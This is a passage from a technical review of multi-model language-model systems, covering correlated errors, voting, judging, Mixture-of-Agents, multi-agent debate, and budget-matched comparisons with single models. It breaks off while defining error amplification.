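Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. They used the published answers of 71 models to 14,042 four-option questions from Helm, a Stanford leaderboard, and of 349 models to 12,032 questions, most with ten options, from a HuggingFace leaderboard. On Helm, pairs of models agreed on 60% of the questions that both got wrong, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the wrong options. On HuggingFace they agreed on 42%, compared with 13% for random choice. Models agreed more often if they came from the same company or had the same base architecture. Pairs of more accurate models also gave the same wrong answer more often, even after the researchers controlled for company and architecture.

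Some of the agreement comes from the questions, because exam questions often include a wrong option that attracts anyone who makes a common mistake. Random choice is therefore a weak baseline. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) sets a stricter one by using the remaining models to estimate how often two wrong answers to each question would coincide. This helps explain the agreement, but a vote fails whether the models resemble each other or the question misleads them all.

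Agreement also rises with accuracy for a trivial reason, since two good models agree whenever both are right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, correct for this with a measure called CAPA:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Chance agreement is how often two unrelated models with the same accuracies would agree. If two models each get 80% of four-option questions right, they agree by chance on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 × ⅓ = 65% of them. If they instead agree on 80%, κ is about 0.42. The full version of κ uses the probability each model gives to every option, rather than only its final choice. Goel and colleagues calculated κ for 130 models on two benchmarks, comparing each model with others of similar accuracy from different developers. Similarity increased with accuracy on both benchmarks.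 It was only slightly higher on harder questions, so they don't think difficulty explains the trend.

A majority vote can do worse than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of the questions right, while the best single model got 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The vote also gave the weakest model as much weight as the strongest.

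Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested all 455 possible groups of three from a pool of 15 current models. On average, the group's vote scored 10 points below its best member on MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice exam, and 2 points below on an easier mix of tests. Chen picked each best member using the same questions, which inflates its score a little, but probably not by 10 points.

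### What pairwise correlation misses

It is tempting to choose a pool by measuring the correlation between each pair of models and keeping the pairs with low values. But pools with identical pairwise correlations can behave very differently. Here are two pools of three models each, with the questions split into four equal groups:

| Share of questions | Models that are wrong in pool A | Models that are wrong in pool B |
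|---|---|---|
| 25% | None | 1, 2 and 3 |
| 25% | 1 and 2 | 1 |
| 25% | 1 and 3 | 2 |
| 25% | 2 and 3 | 3 |

In both pools, each model is wrong on half the questions, and any two models are both wrong on a quarter of them, as if their errors were independent. Yet a majority vote is right on 25% of the questions in pool A and 75% in pool B. A perfect router would score 100% with pool A, where at least one model is right on every question, but only 75% with pool B.

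Chen therefore measures directly how often every model is wrong at once. If this happens on a share β of the questions, a router's accuracy cannot exceed 1 − β. The same limit applies to votes and cascades, since they too return one of the models' own answers. On MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems with open answers, all 67 models in Chen's larger pool failed on 17 of 330 problems, so β was 5.2%. A standard statistical model that used only the pairwise correlations predicted 2.1%. It was accurate for pairs of models but became less accurate as the pool grew. The observed rate was 2.5 times the prediction, but this ratio is uncertain because there were only 17 such failures (90% interval 1.7 to 3.4).

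Part of the apparent room for improvement on multiple-choice tests is luck, as the guessing example for routers suggested. In a set of 130 graduate-level science questions with four options each, there was no question that all 52 models tested got wrong. When Chen removed the options from 79 of these questions and had a panel of five models grade the free answers, there were 10 that every model got wrong.

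Even where combining answers could improve accuracy, the gain may be hard to achieve. On MATH-500, the best single model scored 83.6%, about 11 points below the ceiling of 94.8%. Reaching that ceiling requires an aggregator that can select the right answer even when most of the models are wrong.

### Votes, scoring models and merged answers

A majority vote doesn't require judging the answers, but it works only when answers can match exactly, as numbers and multiple-choice letters can. Ten programs or essays will usually all be different, so none gets more votes than another.

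A scoring model rates each candidate and returns the one with the highest rating, so it can pick a correct answer that only one worker found. The scorer's mistakes limit how often the system succeeds. Suppose each candidate has a 20% chance of being right, and the scorer accepts every right candidate but also 10% of the wrong ones. Then 0.20/(0.20 + 0.08) = 71% of accepted candidates are right. With ten candidates, there is an 89% chance that at least one is right, but a system that returns a random accepted candidate succeeds only 69% of the time, and adding more candidates can't raise that above 71%.

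A scorer's mistakes also tend to favour models that resemble it. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge the free-text answers of 39 models without an answer key. The more similar a model was to the judge, the higher its score, even after they controlled for accuracy. One judge from the Qwen family marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of a larger Llama model's, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version (51% against 41%). A scorer will often accept a wrong answer that it would have given itself, so correlated errors matter between the workers and the scorer as well as among the workers.

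A merging model reads all the candidate answers and writes a new one. It can be right when every candidate is wrong, as when Fugu-Ultra combined two partly wrong answers about a computer game. It can also spoil a correct answer, which a vote would have returned unchanged. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi classes merging as the simplest form of communication between models, since one model reads what the others wrote, while a vote involves no communication.

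### The dispute over Mixture-of-Agents

The best-known system that merges answers is Mixture-of-Agents, which Wang and colleagues introduced in 2024. In the first layer, several different models answer a question. In each later layer, every model reads all the answers from the previous layer and writes an improved one. A single model then merges the final answers. With six open-weight models, the system scored 65.1% on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test in which a language model compares replies with those of a reference model. GPT-4o, then OpenAI's leading model, scored 57.5%. Many readers took this as evidence that mixing different models helps.

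Li and colleagues responded in *Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents* (2025) by keeping the merging step but drawing all the answers from the single best model, a method they called Self-MoA. It beat the mixed version by 6.6 points on AlpacaEval 2.0 and by an average of 3.8 points on tests of knowledge, code and mathematics. They argue that the weaker models added variety but lowered the average quality of the answers, which is the trade-off in the ambiguity decomposition, and that mixing helped only when the models were about equally good.

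Chen tested that condition in 2026. He took six models with similar accuracy, between 74% and 86.5%, and compared combinations of different models with an equal number of samples from the best one. Errors correlated at 0.80 between samples of the same model and at 0.42 between different models. With three answers on each side, the combinations of different models scored 2.7 points higher on average. Their lead ranged from 1 to 5 points across the 60 ways Chen divided the samples. On MATH-500, where the different models' errors were more alike, the lead was 2 points and not statistically significant. Chen considers the advantage supported in one setting but not yet established.

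Li and colleagues' result is compatible with Chen's. Sampling the best model repeatedly is the better choice when that model is clearly ahead, while a mixture may gain a few points when several models are close. How close they are can change with each new release. An ordinary vote is also a serious alternative to both methods. In Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's experiment with an open-weight model on MMLU-Pro, Mixture-of-Agents did not beat a vote that used the same number of tokens.

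### Search and judging on ARC-AGI-2

An independent researcher's system shows how much a good aggregator can add on problems where the majority is often wrong. Each visual puzzle in the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has two attempts to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second and apply it to a new grid. The system, described in *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (Land, 2026), solved 72.9% of the puzzles on the semi-private test, a result announced in February 2026.

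The system generates up to 29 candidate solutions, 21 from GPT-5.2, seven from Gemini 3 Preview and one from Claude Opus 4.5. Some are produced from the puzzle as text, others from an image of it, and others by writing a program that transforms the grid. If the first eight candidates largely agree, the system skips the rest. Three copies of GPT-5.2 then judge the candidates. Each reads all of them with their reasoning and picks a first choice, worth two points, and a second, worth one. Judges may also propose a grid of their own. The two grids with the most points become the system's two attempts.

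GPT-5.2 alone scored 52.9% at its highest reasoning setting, so the system gained 20 points over its strongest component. The system cost $38.99 per puzzle, while GPT-5.2 cost $1.90. In the abstract, Land also compares the system with a standalone Gemini 3 Pro at 54.0%, but the paper's results list that entry as a refinement system by the company Poetiq. ARC Prize (2025), the organisation behind the benchmark, also lists it as a refinement system built on Gemini 3 Pro.

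Land's analysis of the public test, which has 167 test grids, separates the search from the judging:

| Outcome | Test grids |
|---|---|
| At least one candidate was correct | 144 |
| The full system was correct | 128 |
| Gain from judging, compared with submitting the two most common answers | 7 |
| Further gain from grids that the judges wrote themselves | 1 |

By subtraction, a plain vote would have solved about 120, so most of the system's success came from generating many candidates. In 17 cases, the judges did not choose a correct candidate that was available. Land tuned the mix of candidates and the judges on this public test, so the gains measured on it may be somewhat too high, but the semi-private puzzles were new to the system.

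In one of the seven cases where judging recovered the correct answer, 12 candidates agreed on one wrong grid and eight on another, while a single candidate was correct. The judges found that the candidates differed only in how they treated the edge of the grid, and used their two attempts to cover both readings. In another puzzle, where water flows downwards, the test grid had walls, which the examples did not. A few candidates handled the walls correctly, but the judges dismissed them as outliers. The judges had only the same ambiguous examples to go on as the candidates.

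Because GPT-5.2 supplied 21 of the 29 candidates and all the judges, the system is closer to Self-MoA than to an even mixture. Much of its variety came from presenting the same puzzle in different forms. Among the 130 grids for which the system generated every candidate, only the code candidates solved seven, only the image candidates solved six and only the text candidates solved two. A panel of judges from all three companies did worse than three copies of GPT-5.2. Land did not run the whole system without Gemini and Claude, so their contribution is unknown.

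Land submitted the system in December 2025, and by the time he wrote the paper, newer single models had already narrowed its lead at a fraction of the cost. He expected the same search and judging to score higher with stronger models, but to beat the best of those models by a smaller margin.

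## What is gained when the models read each other's work?

Models that read each other's answers, as they do in a debate, might catch each other's mistakes, but they might also copy them.

### A debate, round by round

Du, Li and colleagues described the basic version in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (2023). Several copies of ChatGPT each answer a question alone. The software then sends each copy the others' answers and asks for an updated response. It repeats this for a fixed number of rounds, by which time the copies usually agree.

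In one example, the task is to find the total number of gems in a chest that holds 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies.

| Round | Copy 1 | Copy 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 225, from a wrong equation and some guessing | 595: 175 diamonds, 140 rubies, 280 emeralds |
| 2 | 560: accepts 140 rubies but counts 245 emeralds | 595 |
| 3 | 595 | 595 |

Debate among three copies of a model over two rounds solved 81.8% of a set of arithmetic problems, compared with 69.0% for a majority vote and 67.0% for a single answer. On grade-school mathematics, the scores were 85%, 81% and 77%. The margins of error on that test were almost four points each, so debate's lead over the vote is uncertain. Debate also made at least twice as many model calls as the vote. On factual tests, debate beat a single answer but was not compared with a vote.

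Du and colleagues claim that debate can produce a right answer as well as spread one that a copy already has. In some of their examples, every copy starts out wrong and the group still ends up right. They also found that the copies tended to agree with each other readily. Prompts that made the copies less ready to change their answers led to longer debates and better final answers.

### What a message can add

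There is a general argument that such messages can't help. It uses mutual information, written I(Y; C), which measures in bits how much knowing C reduces the uncertainty about Y. The data processing inequality states that if someone produces M from C alone, then

I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M).

*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) applies this to groups of models. Y is the correct answer, C is everything a single model could read, and M is the messages that models write after reading it. Anyone who has C can write M and then do whatever a reader of M would have done, so the lowest achievable error rate from C can't be higher than from M. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi proves a version for debates. If the models' private evidence adds nothing to what they all share, no transcript of their messages, however long, can raise the best achievable accuracy.

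In an ordinary debate every model has only the question, so the messages would give no new information about the answer to an ideal reader, who draws every possible conclusion from the evidence. The treasure question already determines that the answer is 595, so Copy 2's message added no such information, but it still helped Copy 1. Real models miss conclusions and can gain from more computation, such as reading another model's solution or drawing more independent samples. The theorem doesn't show which is better for the same number of tokens.

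Tran and Kiela describe a further exception. A model may use a long or cluttered text badly, as if it had only a degraded version of C. The inequality compares the messages with C itself, not with the degraded version, so a good summary from another model could be more useful than the full text. In their experiment, however, a single model usually did at least as well as a group when both had the same budget of thinking tokens. The argument also holds only if no new information comes in from outside. A model that searches the web or runs a program can report something that was not in the shared text.

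The argument does not apply when the models have different evidence. Suppose three models each have one random bit, and the right answer is the exclusive-or of the three, which is 1 if the number of ones is odd and 0 otherwise. A model with one or two of the bits can only guess, but a model with all three can compute the answer. In symbols, I(Y; X₁, X₂, X₃) = 1 bit, while I(Y; Xⱼ | Xᵢ) = 0 for every pair. A majority vote over the three guesses is right half the time, while models that share all their bits are right every time.

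In this example, if each model reported only facts that changed its own best guess, none of them would report anything.

### The conformity threshold

Even without new evidence, a debate can raise or lower accuracy, depending on how often models change their minds in each direction. Let a be the chance that a wrong model turns right in one round, b the chance that a right model turns wrong, and p the share of models that are right. After the round, the expected share is

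p′ = p(1 − b) + (1 − p)a,

so the change is a(1 − p) − bp. This is zero when

p* = a / (a + b).

When models read each other's answers, a group whose accuracy is above p* gets worse and a group below it gets better. Suppose a wrong model has a 30% chance of switching to the right answer in each round (a = 0.3), and a right model has a 10% chance of switching to a wrong one (b = 0.1). Then p* is 75%. After one round, a group that starts at 85% falls to 81%, and one that starts at 60% rises to 66%. The stronger group gets worse because it has almost six right models for every wrong one, so more models switch to a wrong answer than to the right one, even though each wrong model is three times as likely to switch. Each round closes 40% of the remaining gap to p*, so after a second round the stronger group is at 78.6% and the weaker one at 69.6%.

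This result, which Sajjadi Mohammadabadi calls the conformity-to-truth threshold, depends on a and b staying the same however many peers are right. Other assumptions are at least as plausible and give different results. If models switch in proportion to the share of peers who disagree with them, and are equally easy to sway in both directions, average accuracy doesn't change. If large majorities are disproportionately persuasive, the pattern is nearly reversed, with mostly right groups improving and mostly wrong groups getting worse.

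Measuring a and b from a debate's records is also hard, because models sometimes change their answers even without reading each other's messages. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time on half the questions and 50% of the time on the rest, and that it answers every question a second time from scratch. About 57% of its wrong answers then turn right and 24% of its right answers turn wrong, though its accuracy stays at 70% and persuasion caused none of the changes. To measure the messages' effect, researchers need a control run in which the models answer again without them.

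The threshold describes the average model, but the system usually ends with a vote, which can become less accurate even when the average model doesn't. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi proves this for models that copy a randomly chosen peer with some fixed probability. Their expected accuracy stays the same, but their answers grow more alike until they all agree. In the earlier example of five voters, copying would eventually reduce the majority's accuracy from 84% to 70%, the same as a single voter's. If each model copies a peer with probability one half, the five answers count as only about 2.2 independent ones after just two rounds.

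### Debate compared with a vote

*Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) argues that debate alone does not raise expected correctness. In the paper's mathematical model, each agent has a weight for every possible answer and chooses an answer with probability proportional to its weight. When the agent reads the answers from the previous round, it adds one to each answer's weight for every agent that gave that answer.

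Suppose each of five agents has a weight of 3 on the right answer and 2 on a wrong one, so it is right 60% of the time. Each answer an agent reads, counting its own, adds 1 to the weight on that answer. On average, three of the five answers are right, so the weights become 6 and 4 and the agent's accuracy stays at 60%. If four are right, the weights become 7 and 3 and its accuracy rises to 70%. If only two are right, it falls to 50%. Averaged over all possible rounds, the gains and losses cancel. Mathematicians call this kind of process a martingale.

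The weak point is that these agents count answers and ignore the reasons for them. An agent that could recognize a sound argument would give it more weight, and the gains would then outweigh the losses. The theorem assumes that persuasion doesn't favour the truth, and only experiments can test that assumption.

Choi and colleagues tested debates among five copies of a small open-weight model, repeating the test with two models on seven benchmarks. As mentioned earlier, a vote over five samples raised the average across these 14 combinations of model and benchmark from 67.0% to 74.7%. A two-round debate averaged 71.5%. The vote used the answers the copies gave before reading each other's work, so the debate used more computation and lowered the average by about three points. Longer debates did not help. With Qwen2.5-7B, one of the two models, the average fell from 73.8% after two rounds to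 70.5% after five.

But nearly all of that three-point loss comes from arithmetic and grade-school mathematics. On arithmetic, Qwen scored 99% with a vote but 76% with debate, which was worse than a single run. On the other five benchmarks, the vote and the debate were level on average, and debate won six of the ten comparisons. Yet Du and colleagues had found debate better than a vote on arithmetic and grade-school mathematics. The models and the number of copies differed, so the two results don't strictly contradict each other, but neither can be a general rule about debate.

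Choi and colleagues also tried a version in which any copy that reached the right answer had to keep it. Qwen's average rose to about 83%. No real system could do this, since it requires the answer key, but the result shows how much a debate could gain if copies never abandoned right answers. Two practical versions pushed the copies towards the majority's answer instead. Both improved on ordinary debate, but the better score, 76.3%, was slightly below the 76.9% from Qwen's plain vote. Giving the copies different roles had mixed effects. A team whose roles included a doctor and a psychologist scored 84.2% on medical questions, compared with 82.4% for its vote, while a similar team for grade-school mathematics scored 80.3%, compared with 93.7% for its vote.

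Sajjadi Mohammadabadi looked directly for the effect of copying, using five instances of Llama 3.1 8B and 250 questions from MMLU-Pro. After three rounds of debate, the instances were unanimous and wrong on 16.4% of the questions, compared with 2.4% for five independent answers. In a placebo debate, where every message from a peer was replaced with one about a different question, accuracy fell from 56.7% to 55.0%, a difference of about four questions. The instances seem to have gained little from what the others wrote.

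### Evidence divided between models

All these tests gave every model the same evidence, which is where the information argument predicts the least benefit. Social psychology has a natural test of the opposite case, the hidden-profile task, which Garold Stasser and William Titus introduced in 1985. Everyone in a group knows some facts that favour a wrong choice, and each member also knows something that the others don't. Together, the private facts reveal the right choice. According to a 2012 meta-analysis that *Consilience* (2026) summarizes, groups spend much more time on shared facts than on private ones, and they find the right answer less often than groups whose members all know all the facts.

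*Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025) introduces HiddenBench, a benchmark of 65 such tasks. In one, four agents must choose where to evacuate people. The shared facts make the school on North Hill look like the worst option, because it lacks privacy and a mudslide has blocked the walking trails. One agent knows that the river is just below the bridge to West City, and another knows that a dam upstream is about to release water. A third knows that a supply truck was heading for the tunnel to East Town, and the fourth knows that a huge fire has stopped it. Each fact looks minor alone, but together they rule out the bridge and the tunnel and leave the driveway up to North Hill.

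Groups of agents with the facts divided among them averaged 30.1% accuracy across 15 models, while single agents with all the facts averaged 80.7%. Discussion raised the accuracy of GPT-4.1 agents from 0.8% to 23.3% on the three tasks used to check the design, compared with 73.3% when they had all the facts from the start. Human groups improved from 12.5% to 38.5%, compared with 60.4% with all the facts. The agents could use a private fact once somebody had mentioned it, but they mostly failed to mention their own or ask for others'. Larger groups did worse. Nobody had told the agents that their information differed, which makes the task harder than many real ones.

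Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's experiment adds a placebo. Each of 200 questions asks which of four candidates has the highest total score over ten criteria. Four criteria, which every agent sees, favour a decoy. The other six favour the right candidate, and each of five Llama 3.1 8B agents sees two of them. These are the results:

| Method | What each agent sees | Accuracy | Tokens per question |
|---|---|---|---|
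| One answer | All ten criteria | 92.5% | 777 |
| Vote over 5 answers | Six criteria | 7.7% | 3,965 |
| Vote over 30 answers | Six criteria | 1.0% | 23,002 |
| Debate | Six criteria | 18.2% | 23,604 |
| Placebo debate | Six criteria, plus messages about other questions | 24.8% | 34,819 |
| Random guess | Nothing | 25.0% | 0 |

The debate scored 17 points higher than a vote that used almost as many tokens. The vote is a weak baseline here, because each agent's evidence points to the decoy and adding votes only makes that mistake more certain. The placebo, which replaced the agents' messages with irrelevant ones, is a better test. If the debate worked because agents passed on evidence, real messages should have scored higher than irrelevant ones, but they scored 6.5 points lower. With 200 questions this difference could be chance (the 95% interval runs from 14.9 points lower to 1.3 points higher),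 but there is no sign that the content of the messages helped.

The placebo isn't perfect. It used 48% more tokens, and because the same four candidate names appear in every question, the irrelevant messages could nudge agents towards other candidates. That may be why its results were so close to random guessing. The real messages mostly reassured agents who were wrong. When an agent and all four of its peers had chosen the decoy, the agent abandoned it 4% of the time in the real debate and 63% of the time in the placebo debate.

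The agents mentioned 63% of their private criteria in their first messages. Each question had ten criteria, two from each agent, and all ten appeared in only 12 of the 200 questions. The chance of getting every fact falls quickly as the number of facts grows. If an answer needs six facts and each one reaches the group with a probability of 0.9, all six arrive only 53% of the time. The debate got just four of those 12 questions right, so the small model also failed to combine the evidence when it had it.

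A reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1 14B, did no better. In a smaller test with 50 questions, it answered all of them correctly when it saw all the criteria and none when the evidence was divided among the agents. About 94% of the text it generated was private thinking that the other agents could not read. Both models are small by current standards, and stronger ones may well do better, but a long private chain of thought could plausibly hinder them too.

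### Where exchange should help

The clearest reason to let models communicate is still that the evidence may be divided among them, since voting cannot recover an answer that no model can reach alone. A product has an advantage over the groups in these experiments because its orchestrator usually hands out the documents. The orchestrator can therefore track which worker has read what, and can instruct every worker to report all the relevant facts before any of them proposes an answer. Li and colleagues found that a simple structured communication protocol substantially improved results in several model families.

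Models can also gain by dividing up the reading. If a question concerns 200 long reports, they may not fit into one model's context, or the model may overlook things in the middle. Ten workers could instead read twenty reports each and pass on what they find, though a model that could read all 200 perfectly would gain nothing from this. The division works well if each worker can tell by itself what matters, for instance when the task is to find every report that mentions a certain drug, but badly if a detail in one report matters only because of a detail in another. In Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's audit of published comparisons, searches that can run in parallel were among the few tasks on which groups of models did better than a single model.

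Checking can help even when all the models have the same evidence, provided that checking is easier than solving. Running a program's tests is much easier than writing the program, and substituting a number into an equation is easier than finding the number. Suppose a checker examines every change of answer during a debate and accepts a share g of the changes from wrong to right and a share h of the changes from right to wrong. Then a becomes ag and b becomes bh. If a is 0.3 and b is 0.1, as before, and the checker accepts 90% of the good changes and 20% of the bad ones, the threshold rises from 0.75 to 0.93. The group whose accuracy fell from 85% to 81% without a checker now improves to about 87%.

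The checker doesn't have to be very good for this. Accuracy rises as long as

h < (a/b) × ((1 − p)/p) × g.

For the group at 85% accuracy, that means the checker must accept fewer than 48% of the bad changes. The requirement gets stricter as the group improves, because there are fewer wrong answers to repair and more right ones to spoil. At 97% accuracy, the checker could accept only about 8% of the bad changes. Another copy of the same model may not be strict enough, because it has the same blind spots.

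There is still little direct evidence that models gain from reading each other's work. In an exploratory test, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi divided the requirements of 80 small Python tasks among three agents and ran unit tests on every program they produced. The share of tasks with a working program was 8.7 percentage points higher with real debate than with placebo debate (95% interval −1.3 to 18.8). The individual programs still passed less often than those of a single model that had read all the requirements.

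## Does a collective system beat a single model on the same budget?

Five models that debate for three rounds make fifteen calls. If they beat one quick answer from one of them, the debate may have helped, or the fourteen extra calls may have. PACE, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's procedure for such comparisons, therefore splits a group's lead over a quick answer into two parts:

lead = (group − best single-model method at the same cost) + (best single-model method at the same cost − quick answer).

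In Choi and colleagues' experiments, debate scored 4.5 points higher on average than a single run but 3.1 points lower than a vote over five samples. Only the comparison with the vote measures the effect of cooperation. The true effect may be even lower than −3.1 points, because a vote over five samples is not necessarily the best use a single model could make of the debate's budget.

### What "the same budget" means

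PACE lists six resources: thinking tokens, total tokens, money, time, the number of independent samples, and calls to outside tools or checking programs. It is hard to match two systems on all six, so researchers are supposed to name the resources they will match before they look at the results. Their choice can determine which system comes out ahead. Ten workers that search at the same time may use twice as many tokens as a single model but finish in a fifth of the time. A group of cheap models may use more tokens than one expensive model and still cost less.

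PACE also sorts single-model baselines into four categories:

| Category | Baseline | What the comparison can show |
|---|---|---|
| A | One quick answer | Whether the whole package beats one answer, for whatever reason |
| B | Several samples, usually with a vote, but no check that resources are equal | Whether communication adds anything to repeated sampling |
| C | A single model under the same cap on a named resource | Which does better under that cap, but not under others |
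| D | A curve of single-model accuracy at many levels of cost | How far the group lies above or below the curve at its own cost |

A group earns credit for beating a baseline only if the baseline used at least as much of every matched resource. A gain is ruled out if a baseline used no more than the group and scored at least as well. Any other result leaves the question open. In Choi and colleagues' experiments, the vote beat the debate while using fewer resources, which rules out a gain. A three-point win for the debate would not have shown that discussion helped, because the debate used more resources.

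For a fair comparison, if the group can run a program's tests, the single model must be able to run them too. The group's budget must also include the search for a good design, because a developer who tries twenty designs and reports the best one may have picked a design that did well by luck. In Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's simulation of twenty designs with no real advantage, a comparison that ignored the search still certified a gain 24.6% of the time, compared with 2.0% for a stricter procedure.

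### The price of a debate in samples

Suppose one sample costs c tokens for the prompt and ℓ tokens for the answer. K agents that debate for T rounds make KT calls of this size. From the second round on, each agent also reads the K − 1 messages that its peers wrote in the previous round, which adds (T − 1)K(K − 1)ℓ tokens. Dividing the total by the cost of one sample gives the number of independent samples that the same tokens would buy:

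k = KT + (T − 1)K(K − 1)r, where r = ℓ/(c + ℓ).

If the prompt and answer are equally long, r is 0.5. Five agents debating for two rounds then use the equivalent of 10 + 20 × 0.5 = 20 samples, so the debate should be compared with a vote over 20 samples, not five. A third round raises the total to 35 samples, or to about 52 if every agent rereads all messages from earlier rounds. Ten agents debating for two rounds use the equivalent of 65 samples, more than three times as many as five agents.

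Sajjadi Mohammadabadi measured token use in the MMLU-Pro experiment described earlier. The three-round debate used 19,571 tokens per question, about as many as 22 samples, and got 56.7% of the questions right. A vote over 16 samples used 13,982 tokens and got 58.1% right. With equal tokens, the 95% interval for the difference runs from a 6.5-point lead for the vote to a 3.5-point lead for the debate, so either could be slightly better, but a large advantage for debate is unlikely. Mixture-of-Agents scored 7.2 points below a vote with equal tokens, and the whole interval (2.8 to 11.8 points) favours the vote. Stopping the debate after its first round and voting would have used 78% fewer tokens and scored 0.8 points lower, a difference well within the noise.

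All these results come from one small model with no separate thinking mode. The experiment was also meant to compare debate with longer thinking, but the version that prompted the model to think more used slightly fewer tokens than the ordinary version.

### An audit of nine studies

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi also reanalysed nine published studies with a total of 516 group configurations. Five of the studies report both a quick answer and a sampled baseline, which gives 318 pairs of comparisons. The group beat the quick answer in 123 pairs, and in 53 of those its lead disappeared against the sampled baseline. The figure of 53 overstates the effect of switching to the sampled baseline, because by the audit's own estimate only 15 of those leads were larger than noise to begin with.

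On average, the groups scored 5.1 points below sampled baselines, 1.2 points below single models with a matched resource, and 3.2 points below a quick answer. Many groups therefore did worse than one answer despite using more computation, though one paper that supplied 180 of the 516 configurations lowers that last average. Under the crediting rule, 51 configurations beat their baseline, 356 did not, and 109 were undetermined.

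These figures describe only nine papers, not the whole field. Six of the nine are sceptical audits, the first five were collected without a search protocol, and only two studies gave the group and the single model equal amounts of a named resource. In the audit's statistical model, the average for those two and the six with sampled baselines is clearly below zero, but the range predicted for a new study of the same kind includes a modest advantage for groups. One method beat its inventors' own baselines by 8.9 points but was 2.4 points behind in a later audit, which illustrates why the choice of baseline matters.

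### 260 configurations

The two studies that held a resource equal across the systems they compared are both large. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025, expanded April 2026) tested 260 combinations of model, benchmark and architecture, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and six benchmarks on which an agent has to act over several steps.

Their five architectures are a single agent, three independent agents, three agents that debate, an orchestrator with three workers, and a hybrid in which the workers can also message each other. The independent agents don't vote. The system merely joins their outputs together, so this design is weaker than the majority votes discussed earlier. Percentages in the last two columns are changes relative to the single agent's score:

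| Benchmark | Content | Single agent | Orchestrator and workers | Independent agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent | Financial analysis | 34.9% | +80.8% | +57% |
| BrowseComp-Plus | Finding information on the web | 31.8% | +0.2% | −35% |
| Workbench | Office tasks with 16 tools | 62.9% | −1.2% | −11% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Repairing real software | 52.2% | −3.1% | −14.9% |
| Terminal-Bench | Command-line tasks | 34.4% | −19.2% | +1.7% |
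| PlanCraft | Making objects in *Minecraft* | 56.8% | −50.3% | −70.0% |

In finance, performance rose from 34.9% to 63.1%, a relative gain of 80.8%. Debate did best on BrowseComp-Plus (+9.2%) and Workbench (+5.6%). Across all benchmarks and group designs, the average change was −0.3%, with a standard deviation of 37.5 points.

Kim and colleagues use examples from the traces to explain the two extremes. To make a wall in PlanCraft, a single agent looks up the recipe, moves the stone into the grid and crafts the wall. For the same task, the orchestrator gave one worker the recipe, another the inventory and a third the crafting, although the lookup is instant and every worker can see the inventory. In finance, one worker could read regulatory news while another read company filings and a third assessed the effect on operations. None had to wait for the others, and the orchestrator then combined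 their findings.

Kim and colleagues give conflicting figures on whether the budgets were equal. They capped the total number of iterations and report an average of 4,800 reasoning tokens per trial for every architecture. But they also report 67.7 successes per thousand tokens for the single agent and 13.6 for the hybrid, even though the two had nearly the same success rate (46.6% and 45.2%). That is possible only if the hybrid used almost five times as many tokens. Elsewhere they put the groups' token budgets at 1.6 to 6.2 times the single agent's.

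Under PACE's rule, the groups' losses in planning still count, since they lost even with extra tokens. It is unclear whether their gain in finance would hold on an equal budget, because a single agent with several times the tokens might also have read more filings. The tests were also small, with 50 questions for finance and 20 tasks each for software repair and the command line. For one model and architecture, a score based on 20 tasks typically has a margin of error of about 20 points either way.

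### The 45% ceiling

Kim and colleagues fitted an equation to all 260 results. In its standardized units, the effect of a larger group is

0.040 − 0.236 × single-agent score.

The estimated effect of adding agents is zero when the single-agent score is 0.040/0.236 = 0.17, which the paper converts to about 45% of tasks solved. The paper concludes that adding agents above that level tends to make the system worse. This is sensible, since a strong single agent leaves fewer errors to fix. Results from three newer models on BrowseComp-Plus also fit this pattern. For example, GPT-5.2 rose from 45% alone to 48% in its best group, while Gemini 3.0 Pro rose from 36% to 50%.

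The number is uncertain. The −0.236 coefficient has a p-value of 0.004 in the ordinary analysis, but this rises to 0.105 when the analysis accounts for all 260 results coming from only six benchmarks. Kim and colleagues still call the ceiling their most robust finding, because the single agent's score remains significant in the stricter analysis. But that score's coefficient is positive, which shows that groups tend to do well on tasks where a single agent does well, not that there is a ceiling. The 0.040 estimate is also uncertain enough (−0.074 to 0.155) to move the crossing point a long way in either direction. Luck alone would produce part of the pattern too, since a single agent with a lucky score leaves the group less room to look better.

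The table has exceptions on both sides of the 45% threshold. Debate improved on the single agent on Workbench, even though the single agent scored well above 45%. On Terminal-Bench, where the single agent scored well below 45%, the orchestrated group's score was almost a fifth lower. A single-agent score above 45% is a reason to doubt that a group will help, but developers should still run the comparison.

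The equation has 20 parameters and explains 37% of the variation in results that it was not fitted to (a cross-validated R² of 0.373). A version that uses only the model's general ability, the number of tools and the number of agents explains 36%, so measurements of how the agents coordinate add very little. The equation is better at ranking architectures than at predicting scores. According to Kim and colleagues, it correctly predicts the best of the five architectures in 87% of held-out cases. But for the three newer models, it predicted each time that the hybrid would be best, and it never was.

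### What "error amplification" measures

The study reports that independent agents amplify errors 17.2 times and orchestrated groups 4.4 times. These figures can't mean that the groups give 17.2 or 4.4 times as many wrong answers as a single agent, because the single agent already fails 53.4% of the time, averaged over the tasks. A group that failed every task would have only 1/0.534 = 1.87 times as many failures.

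Kim and colleagues use two measures with similar names. Task-level amplification is the group's final error rate divided by the single agent's:

A = (1 − group's success rate) / (1 − single agent's success rate).

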